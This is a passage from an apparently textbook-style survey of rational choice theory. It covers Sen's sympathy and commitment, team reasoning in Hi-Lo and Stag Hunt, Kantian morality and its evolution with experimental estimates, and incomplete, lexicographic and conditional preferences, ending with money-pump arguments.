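Guilt and anger can enter a utility function once its inputs include beliefs, because a guilty or angry person still ranks her options and takes the one she ranks highest. Some philosophers and economists think other motives don't work this way. A person may keep a promise she wishes she had never made, or do her part in a joint plan without asking what her part achieves by itself. If such people are not acting on a ranking of their own, adding more inputs to the utility function will not capture their motives.

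### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about others, sympathy and commitment. If hearing about torture makes you sick, you feel sympathy, because another person's suffering lowers your own welfare. If it doesn't make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment. Sen called sympathetic behaviour egoistic in an important sense, because a sympathetic person enjoys other people's pleasure and so may serve her own interests by helping them. He thought that commitment, unlike sympathy, breaks the link between people's choices and their welfare, which much of economics takes for granted.

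Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, warns against reading too much into the description of sympathy as "egoistic". A sympathetic person may feel better after helping without having helped for that reason. Sometimes she doesn't act at all, as when a friend's good news cheers her up. For Peacock, commitment differs from sympathy in the agent's reason for acting, not in the act's effect on her welfare. Sen allowed that a committed act may also be the best one for the agent, as long as she would have done it anyway. Suppose Ann gives to famine relief because she thinks she owes it, and giving also lifts her mood more than anything else she could spend the money on. An observer who sees only the gift can't tell which motive moved her. Sen concluded that evidence of commitment has to include introspection and discussion as well as choices.

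In his main example, two boys find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. "The smaller one, of course," says the first. The second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got.

If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoyed seeing the other boy happy, he would have lost nothing when the other boy took the large one. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small one out of commitment, perhaps to good manners. A utility function that depends only on who gets which apple can't explain why he would have chosen the small apple but complained when he was left with it.

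Peacock discusses a reading on which the boy follows a norm, and reports that the economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example shows commitment at all. There is room for doubt, because the boy may have offered the choice expecting the other boy to be equally polite, in which case he is angry that his gamble failed. Or he may not mind having the small apple but resent the other boy's greed, a motive that the belief-based models can represent.

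### One ordering with too many jobs

Sen's wider complaint was that economists use a single ordering to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what ought to be done, and her actual choices. Someone who saw no difference between these would be consistent, but would also be what Sen called a "rational fool". Sen credited Harsanyi with an advance for separating a person's ethical preferences from her subjective ones. But we can't tell from two orderings what she will choose when they conflict.

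Sen proposed ranking preference rankings themselves. Suppose Ann can order lamb, fish or lentils. By taste, she ranks lamb first and lentils last, but she wishes she liked vegetarian food more, so she places a ranking with lentils first above the one she has. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* points out that this ranking of rankings can affect what she does. She may order the lentils although she still likes the lamb better.

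Sen also applied the idea to the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish player ranks defecting on a cooperator first. A second kind of player might like mutual cooperation best but still prefer to defect on a defector, and a third might prefer to cooperate whatever the other player does. Two selfish players could agree that the third ranking is the most moral and their own the least. If both act as though they had the third ranking, each gets 3 instead of 1, which is better even by their actual, selfish ranking.

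A ranking of rankings can be expressed mathematically, because Ann's six rankings can be numbered just like six holidays. Sen objected only to using a single ordering. But his proposal shares the weakness he found in Harsanyi's. It records which ranking Ann would like to act on, but a person can sincerely wish to be a vegetarian and still order the lamb every time. To predict her choice, we need a further rule for when she acts on the ranking she places higher. *Amartya Sen's commitments* acknowledges that nobody yet has a good theory of how principles, loyalties and self-interest combine into a decision. The proposal is more useful as a description of how people judge their own preferences, which a single ranking of dishes leaves out.

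### Whose goals a committed person pursues

Commitment as described so far separates choice only from welfare. Peter and Schmid explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment* (2005) that Sen made a more radical claim in 1985, when he also separated choice from the person's own goals. He distinguished three assumptions that economists usually make together: a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption, her only goal is her own welfare, and each of her choices pursues her own goals.

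Sympathy violates the assumption that a person's welfare depends only on her own consumption. A woman who gives up her savings to protect a forest she will never visit violates the assumption that her only goal is her own welfare, but she still acts on a goal of her own. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow both violations. Sen makes the stronger claim that a committed person may not be pursuing her own goals at all. In a later example of his, you are enjoying the sun in the window seat of a plane when your neighbour asks you to lower the blind so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. You think the game is a waste of time, but you lower the blind.

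Philip Pettit accepted that commitments matter and that economists had neglected them, but he doubted that anyone acts on goals that are not her own. In his view, anyone who acts deliberately is trying to bring something about. If you lowered the blind on purpose, you wanted it down, or wanted to oblige your neighbour. A commitment can give you a new goal, but that goal is then your own. Peter and Schmid report that Pettit distinguishes phenomenal from non-phenomenal desires. Roughly, a phenomenal desire is a felt urge, while anyone who acts on purpose has a non-phenomenal desire. Rational choice theory can include committed action if it needs only non-phenomenal desires.

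Suppose your neighbour falls asleep with his game unfinished. If his goal had become yours, you would have a reason to wake him, but you probably don't think you have one. You also have no wish to make passengers in other rows lower their blinds. Your goal was something like not standing in his way, which is a goal about your own conduct. Pettit can call that goal yours, which seems right, but his reply then concedes that the theory has to allow goals about how one behaves as well as how things turn out. None of the functions of payoffs in the earlier sections includes such a goal.

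The philosopher Hans Bernhard Schmid took Sen's side. He argued that it makes sense to act on a goal that is not one's own when the goal belongs to a group. For example, a violinist may play a slow movement at the tempo her quartet has agreed on, although she would prefer it faster. On this view, she acts on the quartet's goal, which she does not have as an individual.

Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that one notion of preference can't capture everything that influences a choice. But he thinks recognising several kinds of preference is the wrong response. He keeps a single kind, a person's overall ranking after taking everything into account, and proposes to study separately what goes into it. If Ann orders the lentils because her principles outweigh her taste for the lamb, she prefers the lentils, all things considered.

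This has a practical advantage over ranking the rankings, because it predicts what Ann will do. But if a preference may rest on commitments, satisfying it need not make Ann better off, and an economist can no longer infer her welfare from her choices. That was a large part of Sen's original complaint. Hausman's reply also shifts the hard questions to how preferences form, and no theory of that is as precise as expected utility theory. In the apple example, the boy's overall ranking would have to depend on who did the choosing, which raises the earlier worry that any choice can be explained by adding details to the outcomes. Still, Hausman seems to be right that the weaker kind of commitment doesn't prevent a person from having one ranking that explains her choices.

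### A game that preferences do not solve

Both replies assume that a person who has a complete ranking, and correct beliefs about the facts, can work out what to do. The following game, called Hi-Lo, casts doubt on this. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, and receive these payoffs (the row player's first):

| | Other chooses High | Other chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
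| Low | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Virtually everyone chooses High, but *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* (Gold and Colman, 2018) explains that standard game theory can't account for this. High is the best reply to High, and Low is the best reply to Low. A player should choose High if she thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that the other player will. But he faces the same problem, so his choice depends on what he expects of her, and the theory gives neither of them a basis for forming that expectation.

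Caring about each other doesn't solve the players' coordination problem. They always receive the same amount, so if each puts a weight of 1/2 on the other's payoff, the numbers in the table just become 3, 1.5 and 0. Inequality aversion has no effect because nobody is ever ahead or behind. If the players care about each other's utility instead, the feedback between their utilities multiplies every number by the same factor. Even two people who wanted only the good of the pair would each have to guess what the other would do.

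Gold and Colman review the orthodox answers and reject them all. Harsanyi and the economist Reinhard Selten proposed an extra axiom, under which rational players choose an equilibrium that is better for everyone than any other. The axiom restates what needs explaining, and Harsanyi later dropped it because of an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann about the Stag Hunt game. Two hunters get 9 each if they hunt a stag together. If one hunts a hare instead, he gets 8 and the other gets nothing, and if both hunt hares they get 7 each. Whatever a hunter plans to do, he is better off if the other hunts the stag, so his promise to hunt the stag gives the other no information about his plans.

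Aumann's argument is less damaging in Hi-Lo. A player who planned to choose Low would want the other to choose Low too, so she would have no reason to announce High. Two players who could talk would therefore have little trouble coordinating on High, but people also coordinate on it without talking.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that people are good at coordinating on whatever stands out, and the outcome where both get 2 does. Gold and Colman reply that what stands out is a pair of actions. This gives a player a reason to choose High only if she already has a reason to do her part in the pair, and that prior reason is what we wanted to explain.

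Another answer is that a player with no idea what the other will do should treat his two choices as equally likely. High is then worth 1 on average and Low 1/2, so she chooses High. But if this reasoning is sound, the other player will also follow it and choose High for certain, which contradicts her assumption that his choices were equally likely.

The contradiction arises only if each player knows that the other is perfectly rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Gold and Colman grant that High is easy to explain without these assumptions. For example, a player should choose High if she thinks that more than a third of people follow the equal-chances argument. The standard theory therefore needs only a modest repair to predict what people do. It does worse as an account of rationality, because it would be very odd if High became harder to justify as the players became more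 rational.

### Asking what we should do

In standard game theory, each player asks what she should do, given what she wants and what she expects of the others. The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed team reasoning, in which she asks which combination of actions would be best for the group, and then does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so if both players reason this way and know it, they both choose High without first having to predict the other's choice. Gold and Colman describe team reasoning as making two changes. The player adopts the group's preferences, and she also treats the group as the agent that is choosing. Only the second change solves Hi-Lo. Standard reasoning is then the special case of a team with one member.

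Bacharach thought that people reason as a team when they see themselves as members of a group, which depends on how they think of the situation. He also allowed for doubt about the other players. In Stag Hunt, suppose the team's aim is the largest total, each hunter reasons as a team member with probability *w*, and anyone who doesn't hunts hares. If team members hunt the stag, the expected total is

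18w² + 16w(1 − w) + 14(1 − w)²

If they hunt hares, the total is 14. Hunting the stag is better only if *w* is above 3/4, so a team reasoner may go after a hare for the team's sake. Sugden instead holds that a person is bound to do her part only if she has reason to expect the others to do theirs.

Team reasoning can also explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs, a team that cared only about the total would choose mutual cooperation, which gives 6, compared with 5 when only one player defects and 2 when both do. If a lone defector received 7 instead of 5, though, the same team would want one member to exploit the other. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) objects that the theory is too general, because any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another is best under some group utility function. The objection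 doesn't affect Hi-Lo, where any reasonable aim for the group leads to High. But in games where the players' interests conflict, team reasoning predicts nothing until we specify what the group wants.

The philosopher Hein Duijf argued that we can get the same choices as team reasoning without changing the agent, by giving each player a utility function that values taking part in what the group does. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, replies that this result is too easy to get. If each player has a utility of 1 when both choose High and 0 otherwise, High is never worse than Low, and it is better when the other player chooses High. The same method can reproduce the choices of any theory that specifies each player's strategy. But a player with this utility function is indifferent between both choosing Low and a mismatch, so she is not playing Hi-Lo.

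Colman is right if the numbers in the table are utilities. If they are amounts of money, someone who chooses High may be thinking as a member of a team or as an individual who values being part of the best outcome. We would need evidence about her reasoning to tell which. *Testing team reasoning* reports that identifying with the group is related to coordination, as the theory predicts, although a correlation can't show that identification causes coordination.

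It is also unclear whether people ought to reason as a team. If Ann asks whether doing so would be good for her, she is still reasoning as an individual, and if she asks whether it would be good for the group, she is already reasoning as a member of the team. Gold and Colman conclude that attempts to show that rationality requires people to identify with a group face problems that probably can't be overcome. They think moral arguments are more promising. If they are right, team reasoning would be a rational way for a group to decide, but people could still decide as individuals without being irrational.

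### What if everyone did that?

In 2013 the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull took a different approach, which keeps the individual as the agent and puts a moral question into her utility function. The question, which they trace to Immanuel Kant, is what would happen if everyone acted as she does. If *x* is her own action, *y* is the other player's, and π gives her material payoff, her utility is

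U = (1 − k)·π(x, y) + k·π(x, x)

The first term is what she actually gets, and the second is what she would get if the other player did the same as she does. The number *k*, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. At 0 she is selfish, and at 1 she considers only what would happen if both players acted alike. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, her utilities are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
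|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 3k |
| Defect | 5 − 4k | 1 |

If she can't randomise, she should cooperate with a cooperator when *k* is above 1/2 and with a defector when *k* is above 1/3. Between these values she cooperates only with defectors. A fixed weight on the other's payoff produced the same odd pattern between 1/4 and 2/3.

Unlike altruism, this function can solve Hi-Lo. Against a player who chooses Low, High gives her 2*k* and Low gives her 1, so a *k* above 1/2 makes High the best choice whatever the other does. This works because the function depends on actions the other player might not be taking, as well as on the resulting payoffs. It still differs from team reasoning. Suppose two people get 2 each if one cooks and the other cleans, and nothing if both do the same job. Team reasoners would split the jobs. A player with a *k* of 1 considers only what would happen if both followed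 the same rule, and the best such rule is to toss a coin, which earns each of them 1 on average.

In other situations, Kantian morality and altruism lead to the same behaviour. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends the formula to many people by supposing that each of the others independently switches to the agent's strategy with probability *k*. For example, suppose Ann is one of five people who can each pay 1 to give all five a benefit of 0.4. Paying leaves her 0.6 worse off. If she imagines each of the other four copying her with probability *k*, she also counts an expected gain of 1.6*k*, so she pays when *k* is above 0.375. If she instead puts a weight of *a* on each of the others' payoffs, their gains are worth 1.6*a* to her, and she pays when *a* is above 0.375, so an experimenter who observed only this game could not tell the two motives apart.

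Kantian morality can also be confused with what psychologists call magical thinking, the false belief that one's own action influences the other player's. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) points out that the two have a similar mathematical effect. Somebody who believes that the other player will copy her with probability *k* maximises the same formula as a Kantian, but the Kantian may know that her action has no such influence.

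### How such preferences could evolve

Alger and Weibull arrived at their function by asking which preferences natural selection would favour. Suppose people inherit their preferences, can't see each other's, and leave more descendants the higher their material payoffs. A few mutants appear who play *x* in a population where everyone else plays *y*. If relatives or neighbours tend to interact, a mutant will meet another mutant more often than chance alone would suggest. Call this probability *s*. The mutants' average payoff is then

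(1 − s)·π(x, y) + s·π(x, x)

This is the Kantian formula with *s* in place of *k*. People whose *k* equals *s* choose the action that would earn a rare mutant the most, so no mutant can do better by acting differently.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if everyone defects and earns 1, rare cooperators earn 3*s* on average, so they spread when *s* is above 1/3. If everyone cooperates and earns 3, rare defectors earn 5 − 4*s* on average, so they die out when *s* is above 1/2. We found the same thresholds for *k*. For two siblings who each copy a trait from one parent at random, *s* is 1/2. As Capraro and colleagues note, purely random matching makes *s* zero, and evolution then favours selfishness.

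Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, call this result surprisingly precise, because both selfish and ordinary altruistic utility functions turn out to be less stable than the Kantian one. However, selection acts on what people do, and different motives can lead to the same actions. Clavien and Chapuisat conclude that people can be genuinely altruistic, and that altruism evolved because people mostly directed it at their children, partners and long-term collaborators. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for behaviour that fits the Kantian formula, but it can't show that people who behave this way are asking themselves Kant's question.

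### Looking for Kantian morality in the laboratory

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, looked for such behaviour among 136 participants at Tilburg University. Each participant made decisions in 18 games, all versions of the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game in which one player moves first. Participants said what they would do in each role, knowing that both roles were equally likely, and what they thought others would do. The equal chance of either role gave everyone the same set of strategies, and only then does it make sense to ask what would happen if the other player used your strategy.

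In one of their trust games, the motives can lead to different choices. If the first player doesn't invest, both get 30. If she invests, the second player can either keep 90 and leave her with 10, or give back, so that both get *R*. Suppose Ann would give back herself but is sure that the other player would keep the money. If she cares only about how payoffs are distributed, *R* should not affect whether she invests, because she doesn't expect to receive it. Now let her *k* be 0.25, and suppose she doesn't mind being behind. Investing costs her 20 if she moves first, which is 10 on average over the two roles and 7.5 after multiplying by 1 − k. If both players invested and gave back, she would get *R* instead of 30. Multiplied by *k*, this gain is worth 5 when *R* is 50 and 10 when *R* is 70, so she invests only when *R* is 70.

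Van Leeuwen and Alger combined Kantian morality with inequality aversion, using Fehr and Schmidt's α and β. They set aside 24 participants whose estimates were extreme. For the remaining 112, the median *k* was 0.10 and the mean 0.13, but individual estimates ranged from −0.16 to 0.72. Sorting participants into two types gave these results:

| Type | Share | α | β | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes inequality in both directions | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
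| Dislikes only being behind | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a *k* of 0.10 is far too small to produce cooperation by itself, but it can be enough for someone who also dislikes being ahead. With the first type's weights, cooperating with a cooperator gives a utility of 3 and defecting gives 2.85. Without the Kantian term, defecting would give 3.25. The same person prefers to defect against a defector. The combination therefore produces conditional cooperation, which neither altruism nor Kantian morality could produce alone in this game.

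Including *k* made the model fit clearly better. When van Leeuwen and Alger added terms for returning kindness and unkindness, the fit improved again and the estimates of *k* barely changed, which suggests that *k* was not just capturing reciprocity. The size of *k* is less certain. For the main estimates, they assumed that participants were neutral toward risk, although most chose cautiously in a separate test. When they instead used a utility function that makes everyone averse to risk, the model fit considerably better, *k* rose to about 0.2, and the average β fell to roughly zero. Some choices that looked like a dislike of being ahead may therefore have been caution. For example, a participant may have offered an equal split to avoid a refusal.

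Asking participants for their beliefs also helps to separate morality from magical thinking. A participant who expected others to copy her should have said so, and the model would have counted this as a belief, not as morality. But people can act on a superstition that they wouldn't endorse if asked, as many do when they choose lottery numbers. So the estimates of morality could still include some magical thinking that participants didn't report.

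## Several values that do not reduce to one number

Almost every function so far has given the agent a definite exchange rate between her own money and whatever else she cares about. The manager from the beginning, who cares about her staff and her promises to shareholders, may not have one. We start with people whose values can be combined into one number, to show what she lacks.

### When values add up

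In their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the decision analysts Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa explained how to build one utility function out of several values, or attributes. Suppose Ann cares about her own payoff *x* and her friend Ben's payoff *y*. The simplest combination is additive:

u(x, y) = w·f(x) + (1 − w)·g(y)

Here *f* and *g* each run from 0 for the worst possible payoff to 1 for the best, and *w* is the weight on Ann's own payoff. An analyst can find *w* with one question, much like the one about Cardiff and Bangkok, that asks Ann to compare a certain outcome with a lottery. The certain outcome gives Ann the best payoff and Ben the worst. The lottery gives both of them the best payoff with probability *p* and both the worst otherwise. The certain outcome is worth *w* and the lottery is worth *p*, so the *p* at which Ann is indifferent is her *w*.

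This form is right only if Ann doesn't care which of her payoffs occurs with which of Ben's. Suppose one coin toss gives them both 10 or both 2, while another decides which of them gets 10 and which gets 2. Each person has an even chance of 10 or 2 in both tosses, so an additive function makes Ann indifferent between them. Fehr and Schmidt's player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 values the first toss at 6 and the second at −0.4, so her utility can't be a sum of this kind. If an agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and is indifferent in every comparison like this one, its utility function must be additive.

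Keeney and Raiffa also studied a weaker condition, under which Ann's attitude to gambles over her own payoff doesn't depend on what Ben has, and the same is true the other way round. Her utility then has an extra term:

u(x, y) = w₁·f(x) + w₂·g(y) + (1 − w₁ − w₂)·f(x)·g(y)

If both weights are 0.3 and the payoffs in the tosses are the best and worst possible, the first toss is worth 0.5 and the second 0.3, so she wants the two of them to do well together. If both weights are 0.7, the second toss is worth 0.7, because she mainly wants at least one of them to do well. Inequality aversion fails even this weaker condition, but one function still represents it, so values can interact in complicated ways and still reduce to one number.

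But the analyst's question has to have an answer, and Ann may not have one. She may be sure she wants the lottery when *p* is above 0.6 and the certain outcome when *p* is below 0.4, but have no view in between.

### A small improvement that decides nothing

Suppose option A gives Ann a payoff of 10 and Ben 2, while option B gives Ann 2 and Ben 10. After thinking it over, Ann can't say that either is better. A third option, A+, gives Ann 11 and Ben 2. She prefers A+ to A, since she gains and Ben loses nothing, but she may still be unable to say that A+ is better than B.

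If she were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A plus the extra dollar to B, because by transitivity anything better than A would also be better than B. She doesn't, so she is not indifferent. She doesn't prefer A or B either, so her preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this a preferential gap. Unlike indifference, a gap can remain after one option is slightly improved.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* credits the best-known version of the small improvement argument to Joseph Raz, who compared a career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist, and credits the argument's name to Ruth Chang. R. Duncan Luce had already published a version about preferences in 1958, which he attributed to Raiffa.

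One can resist the conclusion by denying that indifference is transitive. Someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may still taste the difference between one and three. But Ann can see exactly what the dollar changes, and it still doesn't help her with the comparison to B. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions that such arguments need to reveal incompleteness, and concludes that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

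Others think that A and B do have a definite relation that Ann doesn't know. Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so it is indeterminate which of the two is better. Chang accepts that neither is better and that they aren't equally good, but thinks they can still be compared. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that runs from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step up the line can't make two artists incomparable. She concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too, and calls the two "on a par". These proposals disagree about what value is like, but their differences matter less for describing Ann, since on all of them she can reasonably decline to rank A,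 or A+, against B.

Even when people have to choose, their choices might show gaps in their preferences. If Ann owns A and won't swap it for B, and on another day owns B and won't swap it for A+, she isn't acting on a complete and transitive ranking, unless she just dislikes swapping. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers whether such choices reflect a complete ranking plus random error. That explanation is weak because psychologists have found that people's preferences also shift systematically with how the options are presented.

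Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends completeness by arguing that it requires less than people suppose. Ann only needs to be disposed to reach a ranking if she compares two options, just as a calculator can work out sums it doesn't store. This defense covers options she has never thought about, but not A and B, which she has compared without reaching a ranking.

### A set of utility functions

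*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a counterpart to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for such agents. Aumann published a correction in 1964 because one of the theorems needed a stronger assumption. If Ann prefers one option to another, his utility function gives the preferred option a higher number, but a higher number doesn't imply a preference. The function x + y, for example, respects her preference for A+ over A, but it also gives A+ 13 and B 12, even though she has no preference between them.

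A set of utility functions keeps the information that a single function loses. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) showed that an agent who satisfies the standard axioms other than completeness has a multi-utility representation. This is a set of utility functions such that she ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. The paper proved this for prizes that form a compact metric space, such as sums of money between two limits, and showed that the set is unique in a well-defined sense.

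For Ann, we can use the functions w·x + (1 − w)·y for every weight *w* from 0.4 to 0.6. Because they are linear in *w*, we only need to check *w* = 0.4 and *w* = 0.6.

| Option | Utility at w = 0.4 | Utility at w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 2) | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| A+ (11, 2) | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| B (2, 10) | 6.8 | 5.2 |

A+ is better than A in both columns, while B is better than both of them in one column and worse in the other. The set also determines how much A must improve before Ann prefers it to B. Her payoff in A has to rise by more than 4.

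The set does not represent Ann's uncertainty about her true weight. If she thought 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely and averaged them, the gap would disappear, because she would use 0.5, be indifferent between A and B, and prefer A+ to B.

Gambles make the theory harder to assess. In a choice like one the philosopher Caspar Hare imagined, a coin toss decides whether Ann gets A or B. She can take the plain toss or, at no charge, have the prizes swapped between heads and tails and a dollar added to whichever she wins. If heads would have given her B and tails A, heads now gives her A+ and tails gives her an improved B. Whichever way the coin lands, she can't say the new prize is better than the one it replaces. Hare thought she should take the extra dollar anyway, and the set of utilities supports the same choice. If the improved B is (2, 11), the altered toss has an expected utility of 6.5 under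 both weights, compared with 6 for the plain toss.

The result is less satisfactory in a second case, where C gives Ann and Ben 5.5 each. C is worth 5.5 under both weights, so Ann has no preference between C and A, or between C and B. But a coin toss between A and B is worth 6 under both weights, so she must prefer the toss to C, although she prefers neither of its possible outcomes to C. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes an axiom that rules this out: an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He proves that this axiom conflicts with independence when incomplete preferences cover a rich enough range of outcomes, and he takes this as a reason to look for a theory without independence. One could defend the toss as a hedge between the two weights,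 because Ann does well by one of them whichever way the coin lands. This defence is not entirely satisfying, because once the coin has landed she holds a single prize and the hedge is gone.

### When one value always comes first

Ann has trouble comparing A and B because she has too many exchange rates between her values. Someone with lexicographic preferences has no exchange rate, since she won't give up any of the higher value for any amount of the lower one. Lexicographic preferences are still complete. She compares options by the higher value and uses the lower one only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by the next.

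Suppose Ben has told Ann a secret, and she puts keeping it above any amount of money. Write each outcome as a pair, with 1 for keeping the secret and 0 for telling it, followed by her money:

(1, 10) is better than (1, 0), which is better than (0, 1,000,000)

Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst options be exactly as good as the middle option. If she gets the best with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, her expected pair is (p, 10p + 1,000,000(1 − p)). For any *p* below 1, the first number is below 1, so the mixture is worse than (1, 0). At *p* = 1, the pair is (1, 10), which is better than (1, 0). No mixture is exactly as good as (1, 0), so her preferences violate continuity.

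She satisfies the other three axioms. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that anyone who satisfies those three still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a list of numbers, compared in order from the first. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates his theorem and extends it to artificial agents whose rewards are lists. Even without lotteries, a single number cannot represent her preferences if both values vary continuously, although it can rank three certain outcomes as 3, 2 and 1. Each level of the first value would need its own stretch of the number line to hold the levels of the second. Each stretch would contain a fraction that no other stretch does, but there are more levels than fractions.

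Such preferences are a problem because almost everything affects the higher value a little. If going to work raises the chance that Ann lets the secret slip by one in a billion, she should stay at home whatever the job pays. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to accept a fixed loss to remove a risk, however small the risk becomes, though he grants that his argument is weaker against someone for whom the difference in value is infinite. Few people who say that a promise is beyond price behave like this. They may mean that they won't break it on purpose, which is a rule about their own conduct and doesn't commit them to minimising every risk.

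Raz gave another reason for not reading a refusal as a lexicographic ranking. Someone offered a large sum to leave her spouse for a month will probably be indignant. In Raz's view, refusing to compare money with companionship is part of what it takes to be a companion at all. He doesn't think her indignation shows that she values companionship above money, since people who choose money over companionship aren't acting against reason. Chang objects that Raz's account makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. That dependence may be a problem for a theory of value, but the account seems about right as a description of why people won't name a price for their friends.

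### Several selves and conditional preferences

Some theorists model a person as a committee whose members each have a different utility function. In Ann's case, one member puts a weight of 0.4 on Ann's payoff and another puts 0.6, and Ann has a preference only when they agree. If the members instead bargained and settled on 0.5, Ann would have complete preferences and be indifferent between A and B. So inner conflict doesn't by itself imply a gap in preferences.

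If the members vote, Ann's preferences may form a cycle. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May asked 62 students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. The first partner beat the second on two of these qualities, the second beat the third on two, and the third beat the first on two. Seventeen students had cyclic preferences, as they would if each quality had a vote. Such preferences violate transitivity, but they still satisfy independence if every voter maximises expected utility. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives a representation for preferences that satisfy independence, even when they are incomplete, intransitive and discontinuous. It builds on earlier work that replaces a single set of utility functions with coalitions of them.

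The selves may also have different powers. In 1981, the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin described a person as a planner, who cares about her whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can't give the doers orders, but she can limit their options, for example by locking up her savings. Sen's ranking of rankings, by contrast, records which self Ann would like to be but gives that self no way to influence what she does.

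The engineer Wynn Stirling started from a different difficulty in *Theory of Conditional Games* (2012). Sometimes Ann can't rank her options because her ranking depends on Ben's. He lets her hold several rankings, one for each thing Ben might want, and combines them by the rules of probability. Suppose they are choosing between a concert and a film, and each person divides a total of 1 between the options according to how much he or she favours them. Ben puts 0.7 on the concert and 0.3 on the film. Ann would put 0.9 on the concert if he wanted the concert, but only 0.4 if he wanted the film. Her overall support for the concert is

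0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75

Ann may simply take Ben's wishes as a guide to what would be a good evening. She need not be made happier by his happiness, as she would be with the interdependent utilities described earlier. Stirling justified using the rules of probability by a condition he called coherence, roughly that the group never automatically overrides one member's preferences. But Stirling's numbers have to mean more than ordinary utilities do. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so we could not learn from Ben's choices between lotteries that he favours the concert by 0.7 to 0.3 rather than 0.6 to 0.4. Once Ben's wishes are settled, Ann also has a complete ranking. Conditional preferences therefore explain why a ranking changes with the company, but not why she might be unable to rank A against B when she knows all there is to know about Ben.

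### Trading down, step by step

When Ann chooses among A, A+ and B, she can follow a rule of Sen's and take any option that isn't worse than another. This rules out A, which is worse than A+, but allows either A+ or B. The main objection to incomplete preferences is that this freedom can cost her money when she makes several choices in a row.

Suppose she holds A, which is (10, 2). A trader offers her (2, 10) for it, and since that is no worse, she may accept. He then offers her (9, 2) for (2, 10), and she may accept again for the same reason. She now has (9, 2), although she could have kept (10, 2) by refusing to trade. If the trader makes only A worse, her losses stop at (8, 2), because (7, 2) ranks below (2, 10) under both weights. If he also makes B slightly worse each time, her losses can continue for much longer.

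Ann doesn't have to accept, however, and if she stops after the first swap, she has lost nothing she can regret. Gustafsson therefore doesn't rely on this scheme. He first argues that she ought to refuse the first swap as a precaution. It is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free, so if she makes both swaps, at least one must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then (10, 2) is gone and she has no objection to taking (9, 2). The first swap must therefore be irrational, and since its rationality can't depend on what she does afterwards, it is irrational even if she stops there.

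He then turns the precaution against her. Ann again starts with (10, 2), and the trader makes up to four offers:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She ends with (9, 2) | She gets offer 2 |
| 2 | She ends with (8, 2) | She gets offer 3 |
| 3 | She ends with (2, 10) | She gets offer 4 |
| 4 | She ends with (1, 10) | She keeps (10, 2) |

She reasons backward from the end. At offer 4 neither result is worse than the other, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 might therefore leave her with (1, 10), which is worse than (2, 10), and could not lead to anything she prefers to (2, 10), so as a precaution she would accept. Offer 2 is then a choice between (8, 2) and (2, 10), and she might take either. Refusing offer 1 might therefore lead to (8, 2), which is worse than (9, 2), and could not lead to anything better. This time her principles require her to accept,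 and she loses 1 that she could have kept by refusing all four offers.

The weak point is that Gustafsson's principle tells Ann to take the precaution even if she is certain that she would later refuse (8, 2) and (1, 10). Someone who is certain that she won't drink doesn't need to avoid a party just because there will be wine. Ann can also refuse all four offers without ever choosing something she likes less than the alternative in front of her.

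### Remembering what one turned down

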